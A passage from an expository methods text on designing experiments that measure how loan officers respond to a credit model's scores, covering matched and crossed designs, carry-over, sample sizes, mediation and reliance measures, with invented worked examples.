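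The resulting effect is an average over the mix of applicants drawn. In the invented model, two more missed payments add 17 points on average if half of the files have debts of 50% of income and the rest 30%, but 14 if only a fifth have the heavier debts. Officers who follow the score would therefore seem more responsive in a conjoint study with more heavily indebted applicants. Random draws also create implausible applicants, whom the tester has to exclude. Asking loan officers to choose between two applicants would also be odd, since a bank can approve both.

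### One version or both

Suppose the tester chooses the pair of files with one and three missed payments. The tester can show each officer one of the two files, drawn at random, and compare the two groups' answers, or show each officer both files and compare that officer's two answers. The second design removes differences in strictness between officers, which are a large source of noise. It also shows how each officer responds, including opposite responses that cancel out in the group averages.

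Researchers long avoided asking the same people twice because they feared that the first answer would distort the second. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared the two approaches in six survey experiments and found that asking twice gave much the same effects with considerably more precision. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, then ran a much larger comparison, with six experiments in each of three samples and 13,163 American adults in all. In three of the experiments, some people answered one version of a question and others answered both. In one of these, the two versions asked about spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor".

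Jordan and colleagues found that effects were on average 20% smaller when people answered twice. With the same number of people, the standard errors were about half as large, and in the three experiments with two versions they fell by 51% to 69%. They conclude that the gain in precision usually outweighs the bias. That is sensible advice for a small study, but bias does not shrink as the sample grows, so one version per person can be the better choice in a very large study.

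A plausible explanation for the smaller effects is that people remember their first answer and want to appear consistent. McDonald and Hanmer (2023), in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, call this the "opinion anchor" hypothesis. Seeing both versions could instead enlarge the effect, because the contrast draws attention to the one fact that differs. Jordan and colleagues found this in one sample when they asked about a methadone clinic either a quarter of a mile or two miles from the participant's home. The effect was 0.126 on a scale from 0 to 1 among people who answered both versions, against 0.071 among people who answered only one. Perhaps a quarter of a mile means little to people until they can compare it with two miles. But the other two samples showed no significant difference between the designs, so the result could be due to chance.

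A risk score seems especially open to such contrasts because few people can interpret a score of 44 on its own, but anyone can see that it is worse than 32. The survey experiments don't show how strong the effect would be, since members of the public answered short questions without a model's advice. Placing the two loan files side by side would be riskiest, and the tester should avoid it unless officers normally compare applicants that way.

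#### Carry-over between the files

Even when the files are far apart, reading one may change how officers judge the other. Researchers usually randomise the order and hope that such carry-over cancels out. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, work out when it does. With two files and both orders, the average of the two comparisons is

pooled estimate = τ + δ/2,

where τ is the true average effect and δ is the average carry-over in the second answer after the lower version minus that after the higher version.

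Suppose officers refuse 30% of first files that show one missed payment and 40% of those that show three. Officers who have just read about three missed payments find one mild by comparison, and refuse the second file only 26% of the time. Officers who read the files in the opposite order refuse the second one 40% of the time, the same as if they had read it first. Comparing first files gives the correct effect of 10 percentage points, comparing second files gives 40 − 26 = 14, and pooling them gives 12. If reading either version first had made officers 3 points stricter on the next file, the carry-over would have been equal in both orders, so δ would have been zero and the pooled estimate correct.

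Liu and Zhang advise against using a test for carry-over to decide whether to pool first and second answers. They took a "welfare" experiment in which 453 people had answered both versions on a three-point scale, and subtracted 0.20 points from the second answers of everyone in one of the two orders. This simulated carry-over biased the pooled estimate by 0.10, more than a third of the original effect of 0.28, but the usual test failed to detect it. They show that under mild conditions this test has less power than a test of the effect itself using first answers alone. Researchers who rely on it to decide whether to pool will typically report confidence intervals that are too narrow.

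They recommend arguing in advance that carry-over should be about equal in both orders, then reporting how large a difference would overturn the conclusion. By their formula, δ would have to be twice the pooled estimate to account for the whole effect. The first file each officer sees still provides a valid comparison between people, whatever happens later. The loan tester can preserve this comparison by starting every session with one of the two versions, drawn at random. Giving everyone the same practice file beforehand doesn't invalidate the comparison, because it affects both groups alike.

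#### Guessing the purpose

An officer who sees the same applicant again with two more missed payments may guess what the tester is looking for and let that guess affect their decision. Psychologists call this a demand effect. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a survey experiment on automated nuclear weapons, cites evidence from Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson, who told survey participants different amounts about the researchers' hypotheses and found that this made little difference to the results. But those participants had no stake in the answer, while a loan officer whose employer has just paid for a model has a reason to appear to use it, or to appear able to manage without it. The finding therefore applies only partly to loan officers.

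People notice repetition less than one might expect. In three experiments, Jordan and colleagues asked participants the same question before and after showing some of them new information. About 30% gave a different answer the second time, and half of those said their view had not changed. A loan file has details, such as a name and an address, that make it easier to recognise than a survey question, so the tester can give the two versions different names, as long as a random draw decides which version gets which name.

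Filler cases, which the tester does not intend to analyse, also make a pair harder to spot. Fillers with other faults and strengths keep missed payments from becoming the obvious theme of the session, and a suitable mix makes the session resemble a normal day's work. The order should be random, apart from any limits on how close together the two cases in a pair may appear. Chow and colleagues randomised most of the order and found that willingness to seek help fell by about 0.009 points on a five-point scale with each further scenario, though the decline was not statistically significant. Random order protects against such drift if it is real.

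Placing the two files far apart may matter less than it seems. Jordan and colleagues varied the number of items between the two questions, and greater distance did not restore the lost effects. If anything, each extra item reduced the effect by about another 1%, although some of those items were themselves repeated questions, which may have influenced people. Fillers also take time, and busy officers may abandon a long session. *Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* points out that the promised gains in precision rest on the assumption that the choice of design does not reduce the sample. Half a dozen fillers between the versions seems a reasonable compromise for loan files, but no experiment described here has tested that number on professionals.

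### How many people

Suppose the tester wants to detect a rise in refusals from 30% with one missed payment to 40% with three, and each officer sees one file. With a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the rise is real, the standard approximation for the number of people per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

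The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.30 and p₂ = 0.40,

n = 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 353,

so the test needs about 706 officers altogether. To detect a rise of only 5 points, from 30% to 35%, it would need about 1,370 per version.

Few banks have that many officers to spare. If each officer judges both files, the number depends on how many change their decision in each direction. Suppose 17% approve with one missed payment and refuse with three, while 7% do the reverse. The difference is still 10 points, and the requirement becomes

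n = 7.85 × (0.17 + 0.07 − 0.10²) / 0.10² ≈ 181

officers in total. If answering twice shrank the effect by a fifth, to 8 points, with 16% changing one way and 8% the other, the tester would need about 287. That is still well below 706, but the study would then underestimate the effect, and adding officers would not correct it.

Officers can also judge several different applicants. Suppose each judges ten, five with one missed payment and five with three, and nobody sees the same applicant twice. Let ρ be the share of the variation in answers that comes from some officers being stricter than others, and suppose it is 0.2. Because every officer judges the two versions equally often, strictness cancels out of the comparison and the number of answers per version falls to about

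353 × (1 − ρ) = 282.

At ten answers each, 57 officers are enough. This is only true if each officer sees both levels. If the tester gave half of the officers ten files with one missed payment and the other half ten files with three, the number of answers per version would rise to

353 × [1 + (10 − 1)ρ] ≈ 988,

which takes 198 officers in all. Ten answers from one strict officer are largely the same piece of information ten times over.

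Both calculations assume that missed payments have the same effect on every officer. The tester wants to find out whether some officers follow the score and others ignore it. If they do, the average effect depends on who takes part, and more files per officer cannot make up for too few officers. Using ten applicants instead of one also keeps the result from depending on the peculiarities of a single file.

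When no short formula fits the design, testers can simulate the study many times with invented answers and count how often the planned analysis detects the effect. Chow and colleagues ran such a simulation based on pilot data and found that 200 people judging eight scenarios each would give at least 90% power to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation.

### Trying out the files and fixing the plan

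Practitioners can spot faults that a researcher would miss, such as a debt figure calculated in a way no bank would use. Chow and colleagues interviewed six experts for an hour each, then piloted the study with 24 people in three rounds. The experts' comments led them to add a type of task they had overlooked, in which workers seek reassurance about their own view. For the loan files, the tester could ask experienced officers to mark anything that looks invented and to say what they assume about the applicant that the file doesn't state.

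A few files should be repeated unchanged later in the session, with the same score, to measure how often officers contradict themselves, as in Dhami and Ayton's bail study. If an officer reverses 15% of decisions on identical files, a reversal rate of 15% on matched pairs is no evidence of a response to missed payments. The repeats need roughly the same spacing as the pairs, because otherwise a difference between the two reversal rates could be due to officers remembering one kind of file better. Jordan and colleagues' finding that 30% of answers changed can't serve as a general benchmark for inconsistency, because some of their participants had read new information between the two questions.

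Recruitment rules can affect a test's result. Chow and colleagues admitted only people who used AI at work at least a few times a week and did not distrust it, which suited a study of how AI use affects colleagues. In a test of whether officers respond to a model, the same rule would exclude the people most likely to ignore the model. Members of the public are easier to recruit than officers, and an online study can recruit 706 of them, but they lack the training and habits that the bank wants to know about.

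Paying participants raises a problem specific to invented cases. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with AI. Of these, 52 mentioned a bonus, most often for accuracy, but only 12 discussed how pay might have affected the results. Studies that tested the effect of pay had mixed results. One found that rewards affected overreliance on the AI, while another found that the amount at stake made no difference to trust within the small range it tried.

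Invented applicants never repay or default, so officers can't be paid for judging them accurately. A bonus for agreeing with the model would create the response the tester wants to measure. The tester can instead mix in real past loans and base the bonus on those, telling officers that some of the files count but not which. The bonus should also reflect the bank's costs. If a default costs the bank far more than a lost customer, a scheme that penalises both mistakes equally will make officers more lenient than they are at work.

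Preregistration, a dated public record of the plan, keeps the tester from choosing the analysis after seeing the answers. For the loan study, it should name the main pair, the expected direction of the effect, the number of officers, the rules for excluding inattentive ones and the score that each file will display. It should also say whether the main estimate will pool both answers or use first files only, since Liu and Zhang show how misleading that choice can be when it depends on the data. Plans can still change. Jordan and colleagues presented a less flexible analysis of spacing than they had planned, and their registered prediction that asking twice would not bias the effects turned out to be wrong. They reported both, so readers can judge whether the change matters.

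## Separating the model's influence from the person's own reading of the case

In a plain matched pair, an officer who compares a file with one missed payment to a file with three sees both a worse record and a model score of 44 instead of 32. The difference between answers to the two files measures only the total response, however many officers take part. To separate the record's direct effect from its effect through the model, the tester needs files in which the record and the score do not change together.

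### Writing the split down

Let x be the fact that changes and m(x) the score the model gives at that value. The officer's answer is then D(x, m(x)), with the other facts fixed. If x can change by very small amounts, as debts can, the chain rule gives

dD/dx = ∂D/∂x + (∂D/∂m) × (dm/dx).

The term ∂D/∂x is the direct effect, the rate at which the answer changes with the fact when the score is held fixed. The product is the effect through the model. Suppose officers rate each applicant's risk from 0 to 100, and their ratings rise by 0.3 for each extra percentage point of debt and by 0.5 for each extra point of score. The invented model adds 0.4 points to the score per percentage point of debt, so the total response is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. If the model did not use debt or the officers ignored the score, the product would be zero.

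Missed payments come in whole numbers, and the score jumps when debts pass 40%, so the tester also needs a version for larger changes. It uses an intermediate file, here one with three missed payments that still displays 32. Adding and subtracting the officer's answer to that file gives

D(3, 44) − D(1, 32) = [D(3, 32) − D(1, 32)] + [D(3, 44) − D(3, 32)].

The left-hand bracket gives the direct effect, because the record changes while the score stays at 32. The right-hand bracket gives the effect through the model, because only the score changes. The equation holds whatever rule the officer uses, since D(3, 32) cancels out. It would also hold with the other possible intermediate file, which has one missed payment and displays a score of 44.

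### The crossed design

A crossed design includes both intermediate files, so each level of the fact appears with each displayed output. Suppose the invented officers give these mean risk ratings:

| | Displayed score 32 | Displayed score 44 |
|---|---|---|
| One missed payment | 35 | 41 |
| Three missed payments | 43 | 49 |

The plain matched pair is the top left and bottom right files, and the total response is 49 − 35 = 14 points. With the score held at 32, the worse record adds 8 points. Raising the score to 44 then adds 6. Changing the score first gives the same amounts, 6 for the score and 8 for the record.

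An officer who saw the same applicant and record with two different scores would realise that the scores did not come from the file. The tester can avoid this by giving each officer four different applicants, one for each cell of the table, and rotating the applicants among the cells from one officer to the next.

One intermediate file is enough to split the total response, but the tester needs both to check whether the two routes agree, which takes many ratings. If ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points and each file receives 100 independent ratings, the estimated effect of the score has a standard error of 2.1 points when it comes from one row and 1.5 points when it is averaged over both. The check uses the difference between the two rows' estimates, which has a standard error of 3 points.

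### When the split depends on the starting point

Suppose the last rating is 55 instead of 49, so the total response is 20. Changing the record first gives a direct effect of 8 and a model effect of 12, while changing the score first gives a direct effect of 14 and a model effect of 6. Measuring both effects from the base case gives 8 + 6 = 14. The missing 6 points are the interaction, 55 − 43 − 41 + 35. They appear only when the bad record and the high score occur together, so the ratings don't determine how to divide them between the two.

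Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, proves a general rule that explains the discrepancy. The total effect of a change equals its direct effect minus the indirect effect of the *reverse* change. In the example, the indirect effect of the reverse change is −12, because lowering the score from 44 to 32 on the file with three missed payments lowers the rating by 12. The total effect is therefore 8 − (−12) = 20. In a linear system, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

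The direct and indirect effects can even both be zero when the total effect is not. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie about a drug that activates a protein and then attacks a disease together with it. Neither the drug nor the activated protein does anything without the other, so both effects are zero although the treatment works. An officer who refuses only applicants with both at least two missed payments and a score of at least 40 would produce the same result.

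Yes-or-no decisions can create interactions of this sort from ratings that have none. With the original ratings of 35, 41, 43 and 49, an officer who refuses at 45 or above refuses only the last file, so neither change alone affects the decision. With a cutoff of 40, either change alone is enough for a refusal, so each seems to account for the whole response. This is a good reason to ask for a rating as well as a decision.

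Some methods report the interaction separately. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes one by VanderWeele that has four components. If the tester holds the score at 32, the 20 points consist of 8 from the record alone, 6 from the score alone and 6 from the two together, and the fourth component is zero. If the tester holds it at 44, the direct effect is 14 and the fourth component is −6, so the total is still 20. The tester can also average the two routes, which gives 11 for the direct effect and 9 for the model. The two averages always add up to the total, but they don't show how much the effects differ between files.

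The choice should depend on what the bank wants to know. If the bank is considering a model that treats every applicant as having missed one payment, the file with three missed payments would display 32, so the relevant direct effect is 8. Pearl gives a similar reason for caring about such effects, using the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may alter how well the drug works. A manufacturer that wants to eliminate the headaches needs to know how well the drug would work if patients took only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug.

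### Algorithmic sensitivity

Each row of the crossed table compares the same file under two scores, so it measures the algorithmic sensitivity that Lee and colleagues estimated in admissions. For a more favourable output H and a less favourable output L,

AS(H, L) = E[Y(H) − Y(L)],

where Y(H) is the decision a case would receive if H were on display, with 1 for a favourable decision and 0 for an unfavourable one, and E is the average over cases. Low scores are favourable in the loan example. If officers approved 70% of a set of files displaying 32 and would approve 60% of the same files displaying 44, the sensitivity would be 0.10. A negative value would mean that officers react against the score.

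In the original table, displaying 44 instead of 32 raises the risk rating by 6 points in both rows. If the last cell is 55, the rating rises by 6 points for files with one missed payment and 12 points for files with three, so the average increase depends on the mix of files.

High sensitivity doesn't by itself mean that missed payments affect decisions through the model. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) points out that the effect of an intermediate variable, with the original cause held fixed, is not an indirect effect of that cause. Officers might rate an applicant 6 points higher at a score of 44 even if the bank's model ignored missed payments. The two effects are equal only when the displayed scores are the ones the model gives for the two levels of missed payments.

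Multiplying an average model response by an average sensitivity is also risky. Two more missed payments add 12 points to the score of applicants with debts of 30% of income and 22 points to the score of those with debts of 50%. Suppose officers raise their ratings by half a point per point of score for the applicants with lower debts but ignore the score for the others, whom they already consider risky. With equal numbers of both, the average effect through the model is (6 + 0)/2 = 3 points, but multiplying the averages gives 17 × 0.25 = 4.25. The product can even have the wrong sign, as in an example from Imai (2022), *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms*, where a treatment raises the intermediate variable by 0.2 on average and that variable raises the outcome by 0.2 on average, yet the indirect effect is −0.2.

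### Links to causal mediation

The displayed score is what statisticians call a mediator, a variable that carries part of an effect. The difference between the two files displaying 32 is a controlled direct effect, because the tester sets the mediator to the same value in both. A *natural* direct effect is measured with the mediator at the value it would have taken without the change. Pearl illustrates the difference with a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because the patient takes no aspirin when untreated. The controlled direct effect is not zero if the experimenter gives the patient aspirin in both conditions.

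Natural effects are usually hard to measure because researchers cannot observe the value the mediator would have taken if the same person had been treated differently. Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation*, a study of how voters judge candidates for mayor. Voters may infer a candidate's party from the candidate's race, and they may differ in which party they infer. If an experiment states the party, voters no longer have to guess, so researchers cannot see how much of the effect of race normally works through these guesses. The researchers therefore had a separate group guess the party from the other details, and combined the guesses with an experiment that randomized both race and party. Race had a strong indirect effect through party, while political experience had a large direct effect and only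 a small indirect one.

Aklin and colleagues had to assume that, once the analysis accounts for voters' background, voters who make different guesses do not also judge candidates differently. They note that this assumption holds automatically if the researcher can predict the mediator perfectly. The loan tester can predict the mediator, which is the score, because the saved scores are 32 for one missed payment and 44 for three, whichever officer reads the file. Holding the score at 32 therefore gives the natural direct effect as well as the controlled one.

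The tester must still assume that officers respond to a score the tester chose as they would to the same score from the model. An officer who knows the model well might see a score of 44 on a file with one missed payment, decide that something has gone wrong and ignore it. The rating for that file might then be 37 instead of 41. Along the route that changes the score first, the effect through the model would seem to be 2 instead of 6, and the direct effect 12 instead of 8. The total would remain 14, since both files in the original pair show the model's actual scores.

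### Why regression on ordinary files falls short

Without using untrue scores, a tester can't separate the influence of the score from that of the facts by running a regression on ratings of the matched pair alone, because the pair's scores follow the formula 26 + 6p exactly. Any weights of b per missed payment and c per point of score fit the 14-point difference equally well if b + 6c = 7, and adding more officers would not change this. For example, an officer who gives missed payments 7 points each and ignores the score fits, and so does one who gives 1 point per missed payment and 1 per point of score.

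Varying other facts seems to solve the problem, but the solution relies on an assumption. Take an invented officer who never looks at the score and gives these ratings:

| | Debts 30% | Debts 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One missed payment | 35 | 45 |
| Three missed payments | 43 | 58 |

The model scores the same files 32, 45, 44 and 67, reading along the rows. A regression on missed payments, debts and score reproduces all four ratings exactly, with a weight of 0.5 per point of score. But the ratings follow this pattern only because the officer thinks missed payments are worse when debts are high. The model has a similar interaction, and the regression has no separate term for the officer's, so the officer's interaction appears as weight on the score. If the tester added that term, these four files could no longer determine the weight of the score.

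*Decision-aid or Controller?* identifies when a record of past decisions is enough to recover how a person uses a model's recommendations. Even if the model always gave its honest recommendation, the record is enough if the analyst knows the mathematical form of the person's rule and the recommendations vary in ways that the visible facts do not explain. For the type of rule the paper studies, two cases that look identical to the person but carry different recommendations are enough, as long as the visible facts also vary sufficiently across cases. The crossed design creates such cases deliberately, so the tester does not have to guess the form of the rule.

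A bank's past files cause a further problem if the analyst's data lack something that both the officer and the model saw. If the data omit years in the job, for example, the analyst will attribute the officer's own preference for stable employment to the score. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2016) warn in *Explaining Causal Findings Without Bias* that the common practice of controlling for a variable on the causal path to see whether the original effect disappears may give biased estimates.

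### Displaying a score the model would not give

Two of the four files in the crossed design show a score that the model would not give them. Testers can handle this in several ways, each with drawbacks.

#### Substituting the score without saying so

The tester can print a score of 44 on the file with one missed payment and let officers believe the model produced it. This looks most like ordinary work and allows any combination of fact and score. But it deceives the officers, and those who know the model may become suspicious if the score is changed by a large amount. Smaller changes are more believable but have smaller effects.

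Showing loan officers false scores cannot cause anyone to be refused a loan if the applicants are invented. Lee and colleagues considered it ethically impermissible to show less favourable scores for real college applicants, because this would knowingly disadvantage them. Even with invented applicants, the officers might leave the study with a false idea of a model they use every day. The tester should therefore debrief them by showing which scores were substituted, giving the true ones and letting them withdraw their answers. If officers are debriefed right after taking part, they may tell colleagues who have yet to do so, but waiting until the end of the study leaves them misinformed for longer. Warning everyone beforehand that some scores may be untrue is more honest, but could lead officers to look for the false ones.

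#### Making the score openly hypothetical

The tester can instead ask, "Suppose the model had given this applicant 44. How would you rate the risk?" This involves no deception and still lets the tester pair any case with any score. But officers may describe how they think a sensible person *should* treat the score, which may differ from how they respond when they believe the model actually gave it. They may also invent a reason for the score, such as an undisclosed default. The approach suits participants who have never used the model, because they have no clear expectation of what score it should give.

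#### Using an input that only the model receives

Suppose the bank's model also used information about the applicant's current account that officers do not see, and this information could lower the score by 12 points, leave it unchanged or raise it by 12. The file with one missed payment and the file with three could then each truthfully display a score of 32 or 44. The tester would have to choose the hidden information independently of everything else in the file.

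Officers who know that the model uses this information may reasonably treat an unexpected score as new information about the account. They may then respond more strongly than they would to a score that only summarises the file in front of them, because they are also responding to facts they cannot see. The method could therefore overstate how much missed payments matter through the original model. If officers do not know about the extra input, the scores are true, but the tester has left out something that affects how officers should read them.

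#### Using two real models that disagree

The loan tester could copy the admissions experiment by finding a second model that gives this applicant 12 points more, perhaps because it gives less credit for three years in a job. The second model would score the applicant 44 with one missed payment and 56 with three. The tester could then truthfully show a score of 32 or 44 with one missed payment, and 44 with three. These three files are enough to separate the two effects. Using the ratings in the original table, the effect through the model is 41 − 35 = 6 and the direct effect is 49 − 41 = 8. To find the interaction, the tester would also need a third, more lenient model that scores the file with three missed payments at 32.

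This keeps the scores genuine, and officers can know that more than one model is in use, as long as they don't know which one produced a given score. But the bank has to build another credible model, and the tester can study only the cases on which the models disagree and the score differences they happen to produce.

A jump in a single model's score can sometimes also separate the model's influence from the officer's own reading. For an applicant with three missed payments and three years in the job, raising debts from 40% to 41% of income moves the invented score from 48 to about 63. Few officers would care about one percentage point of debt, so a large change in their ratings would probably come from the score. That reasoning fails if the bank has taught officers to treat 40% as a limit.

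Genuine scores are worth the effort when testing officers who use the model every day, because they are the most likely to recognise a substituted score and they have to keep working with the model after the test.

### Adding files without a score

The crossed design shows how ratings change with the score, but not how they differ from ratings made without one. To measure that difference, the tester needs a no-model arm, a group of files without the model's output. Suppose officers give files with one missed payment a mean rating of 38 when they see no score, 35 when they see a score of 32, and 41 when they see a score of 44. If half of these files showed each score, the mean rating would be 38, the same as without a score, even though officers respond to both scores. A study that only compares decisions made with and without a model, as *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human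 Decision-Making* did for pretrial risk scores, can therefore miss responses to the score's value.

The no-model arm also shows how much removing the model would shrink the difference between the two applicants' ratings. The ratings differ by 14 points when officers see the true scores and by 10 when they see no score. The remaining difference is larger than the direct effect of 8, perhaps because officers pay more attention to missed payments when they have no score.

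Officers may also guess the missing score. An officer who has used the model for years may see three missed payments, expect a score in the forties and rate the applicant accordingly, so leaving the score out does not hold it fixed. In *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018) propose a design that either provides or withholds information about a mediator, and say that it cannot identify indirect effects on its own. The difference between the two conditions can also include an interaction. The loan tester can ask a separate group of officers to guess the score from each file, as Aklin and colleagues did for party. If their guesses are close to 32 and 44, officers in the no-model arm may still be responding to the model from memory.

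## Measuring the response and interpreting it

The best measure of the officers' response depends on whether they give estimates or make choices, how many files each of them judges and whether anyone knows the right answers.

### Numerical estimates

The simplest measure is |u₂ − m|, the distance between the officer's estimate after seeing the model's output, u₂, and the output itself, m. Both must be on the same scale, so suppose the officers estimate risk in the same points as the model. An officer who settles on 42 when the output is 44 is only 2 points away, but might have said 42 without seeing the output.

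To find out, the tester can ask for a first estimate, u₁, before displaying the score. Psychologists call this sequence a judge-advisor system. They usually summarise the result as the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the output that the person moves:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|.

An officer who first says 28, sees a score of 44 and settles on 36 has moved 8 of the 16 points towards the score, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. The weight is 0 if the officer ignores the score and 1 if they adopt it. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combines 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

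The vertical bars remove the direction of the movement, so an officer who reacts against the score and drops from 28 to 20 would also get 0.5. Many researchers therefore leave the bars out, which makes this officer's weight −0.5.

Either version becomes unstable when the first estimate is close to the output. If an officer starts at 43 and the score is 44, a final estimate of 45 gives a weight of 2 and one of 42 gives −1, though the officer has moved only a point or two. A first estimate of exactly 44 leaves the weight undefined. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), where participants revised forecasts after seeing advice, the analysis excluded advice less than five units from the first forecast and truncated the other weights to between 0 and 1. The average weights were 0.38 for a company's AI, 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. In *Stuck on Suggestions*,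 Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) warn that truncation can distort the mean and hide the true strength of the response. Excluding small gaps also removes the officers who agreed with the model from the start, and they may differ from the rest.

Rosbach and colleagues also discuss a variant that always lies between 0 and 1:

|u₂ − u₁| / (|u₂ − m| + |u₂ − u₁|).

This measure also loses the direction of the change. If an officer's first estimate is 28 and the score is 44, moving away from the score to 20 gives 8/(24 + 8) = 0.25, and moving toward it to 32 also gives 4/(12 + 4) = 0.25.

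Rebholz, Biella and Hütter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, propose estimating the weight by regression instead. A poster by Rebholz (2023) gives the equation for a single piece of advice:

u₂ = ω × m + (1 − ω) × u₁ + error,

where the weight ω can vary between people and between tasks. Nothing is divided by a small gap, so near-agreement causes no trouble, but large gaps count for more. Suppose an officer moves 2 points when the score is 2 points away and 4 points when it is 20 away. The two ratios are 1 and 0.2, which average 0.6. A simple least-squares fit gives (2 × 2 + 20 × 4) / (2² + 20²) = 0.21. Such a large discrepancy is a sign that the officer's weight depends on the distance.

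The weight people give to advice often depends on how far it is from their own first estimate. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) describes a first experiment in which 27 students estimated the distances between European capitals. The researchers generated the advice by raising or lowering each student's first estimate by 5% to 75%. Students gave less weight to advice that was very near or very far than to advice in between. When the advice was nearest, they kept their first estimate about 80% of the time, yet became more confident in it. People can therefore use advice as reassurance even when its measured weight is zero. The loan tester should ask for confidence as well as an estimate, and compare weights only between files where the score is about equally far from the first estimate.

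Asking for a first estimate may also make officers reluctant to change it a moment later. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's prediction. In a regression of the final estimates, the AI's prediction had nearly as much influence as the expert's own earlier estimate, and its influence grew under time pressure. A drawback of the long gap is that an expert's opinion of an image can change in two weeks without any advice.

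### Choices

Most loan decisions are a choice between approval and refusal. Suppose the bank's model recommends refusal at a score of 40 or more. The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the recommendation. The switch rate is the share of the officer's initial disagreements with the recommendation in which the officer then changed the decision to match it.

The rate at which people agree with a model can be very different from the rate at which they switch to its answer. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 30 participants used census profiles to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then saw one AI's prediction and decided again. Their final answers agreed with the AI 86% of the time, but they switched in only 54% of the cases where they had first disagreed. If participants hardly ever abandoned an answer that the AI shared, about 70% of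 their first answers must have already matched the AI's (70 + 0.54 × 30 ≈ 86), so most of the final agreement did not result from its advice.

When the right answers are known, a tester can also ask whether people switched at the right moments. Tsuchiya and Baba use two common measures:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, among those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
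- Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their answer, among those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Someone who switches without any idea of who is right will switch equally often in both situations, so the two measures will add up to 1. With one AI in Tsuchiya and Baba's study, the measures were 0.59 and 0.49 for income, which add up to 1.08. They were 0.36 and 0.73 for predicting whether defendants would reoffend, which add up to 1.09, and 0.42 and 0.56 for predicting whether speed daters would want to meet again, which add up to 0.98. Participants were much more willing to follow the AI about income than about crime, but they didn't seem much better than chance at telling when to follow it in any of the tasks. Each group had 30 people or fewer and individuals varied widely, so the small differences between the sums mean little.

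Such results are hard to compare across studies because the same response can have different names. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares three schemes, in which giving up a wrong answer for the AI's right one is called "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" and "beneficial over-reliance" respectively. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that ten used the first scheme, ten the second and two the third. Publishing the raw counts for every combination of first answer, advice and final answer lets readers calculate whichever measure they prefer.

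#### Discrimination and threshold

Signal detection theory separates how well a person tells two kinds of case apart from how much evidence the person requires before acting. Suppose the officers judge real past loans. Call it a hit when they refuse a loan that ended in default, and a false alarm when they refuse one that the borrower repaid. If H and F are the rates of hits and false alarms,

- discrimination: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)
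- threshold: c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where Z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve, so that Z(0.5) = 0. A lower c means that the officer refuses on weaker evidence.

Without the score, the invented officers refuse 60% of the loans that defaulted and 30% of those that borrowers repaid. With the score, they refuse 72% and 42%. Discrimination is 0.78 both times, but the threshold falls from 0.14 to −0.19. If the files contain equal numbers of defaults and repayments, the officers are right 65% of the time with or without the score. The score makes them refuse 12 more applicants in every hundred, but a tester who looked only at accuracy would see no change.

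*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports a shift of this kind. The 290 participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a proposed theme was present. Some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Their thresholds were 0.19 to 0.34 lower than those of participants who had no AI, depending on what accompanied the recommendation. Accuracy and discrimination did not differ significantly.

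These formulas assume that the evidence for each kind of case follows a normal curve with the same spread. They also give no usable result if an officer refuses all or none of the cases of one kind, because Z is then infinite. This happens easily when each officer judges ten files. The usual remedy is to add half a case to each count.

Invented applicants have no outcomes, but the tester can still use signal detection theory by using a fact in the application, such as the number of missed payments, to define the two kinds of case. If refusing an applicant with three missed payments counts as a hit and refusing one with one missed payment counts as a false alarm, d′ measures how sharply the officer's decisions separate the two records, but no longer measures whether those decisions are right.

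### A separate set of weights for each officer

When each officer judges many files, the tester can run a separate regression for every officer:

rating = a + b × missed payments + c × displayed score + error.

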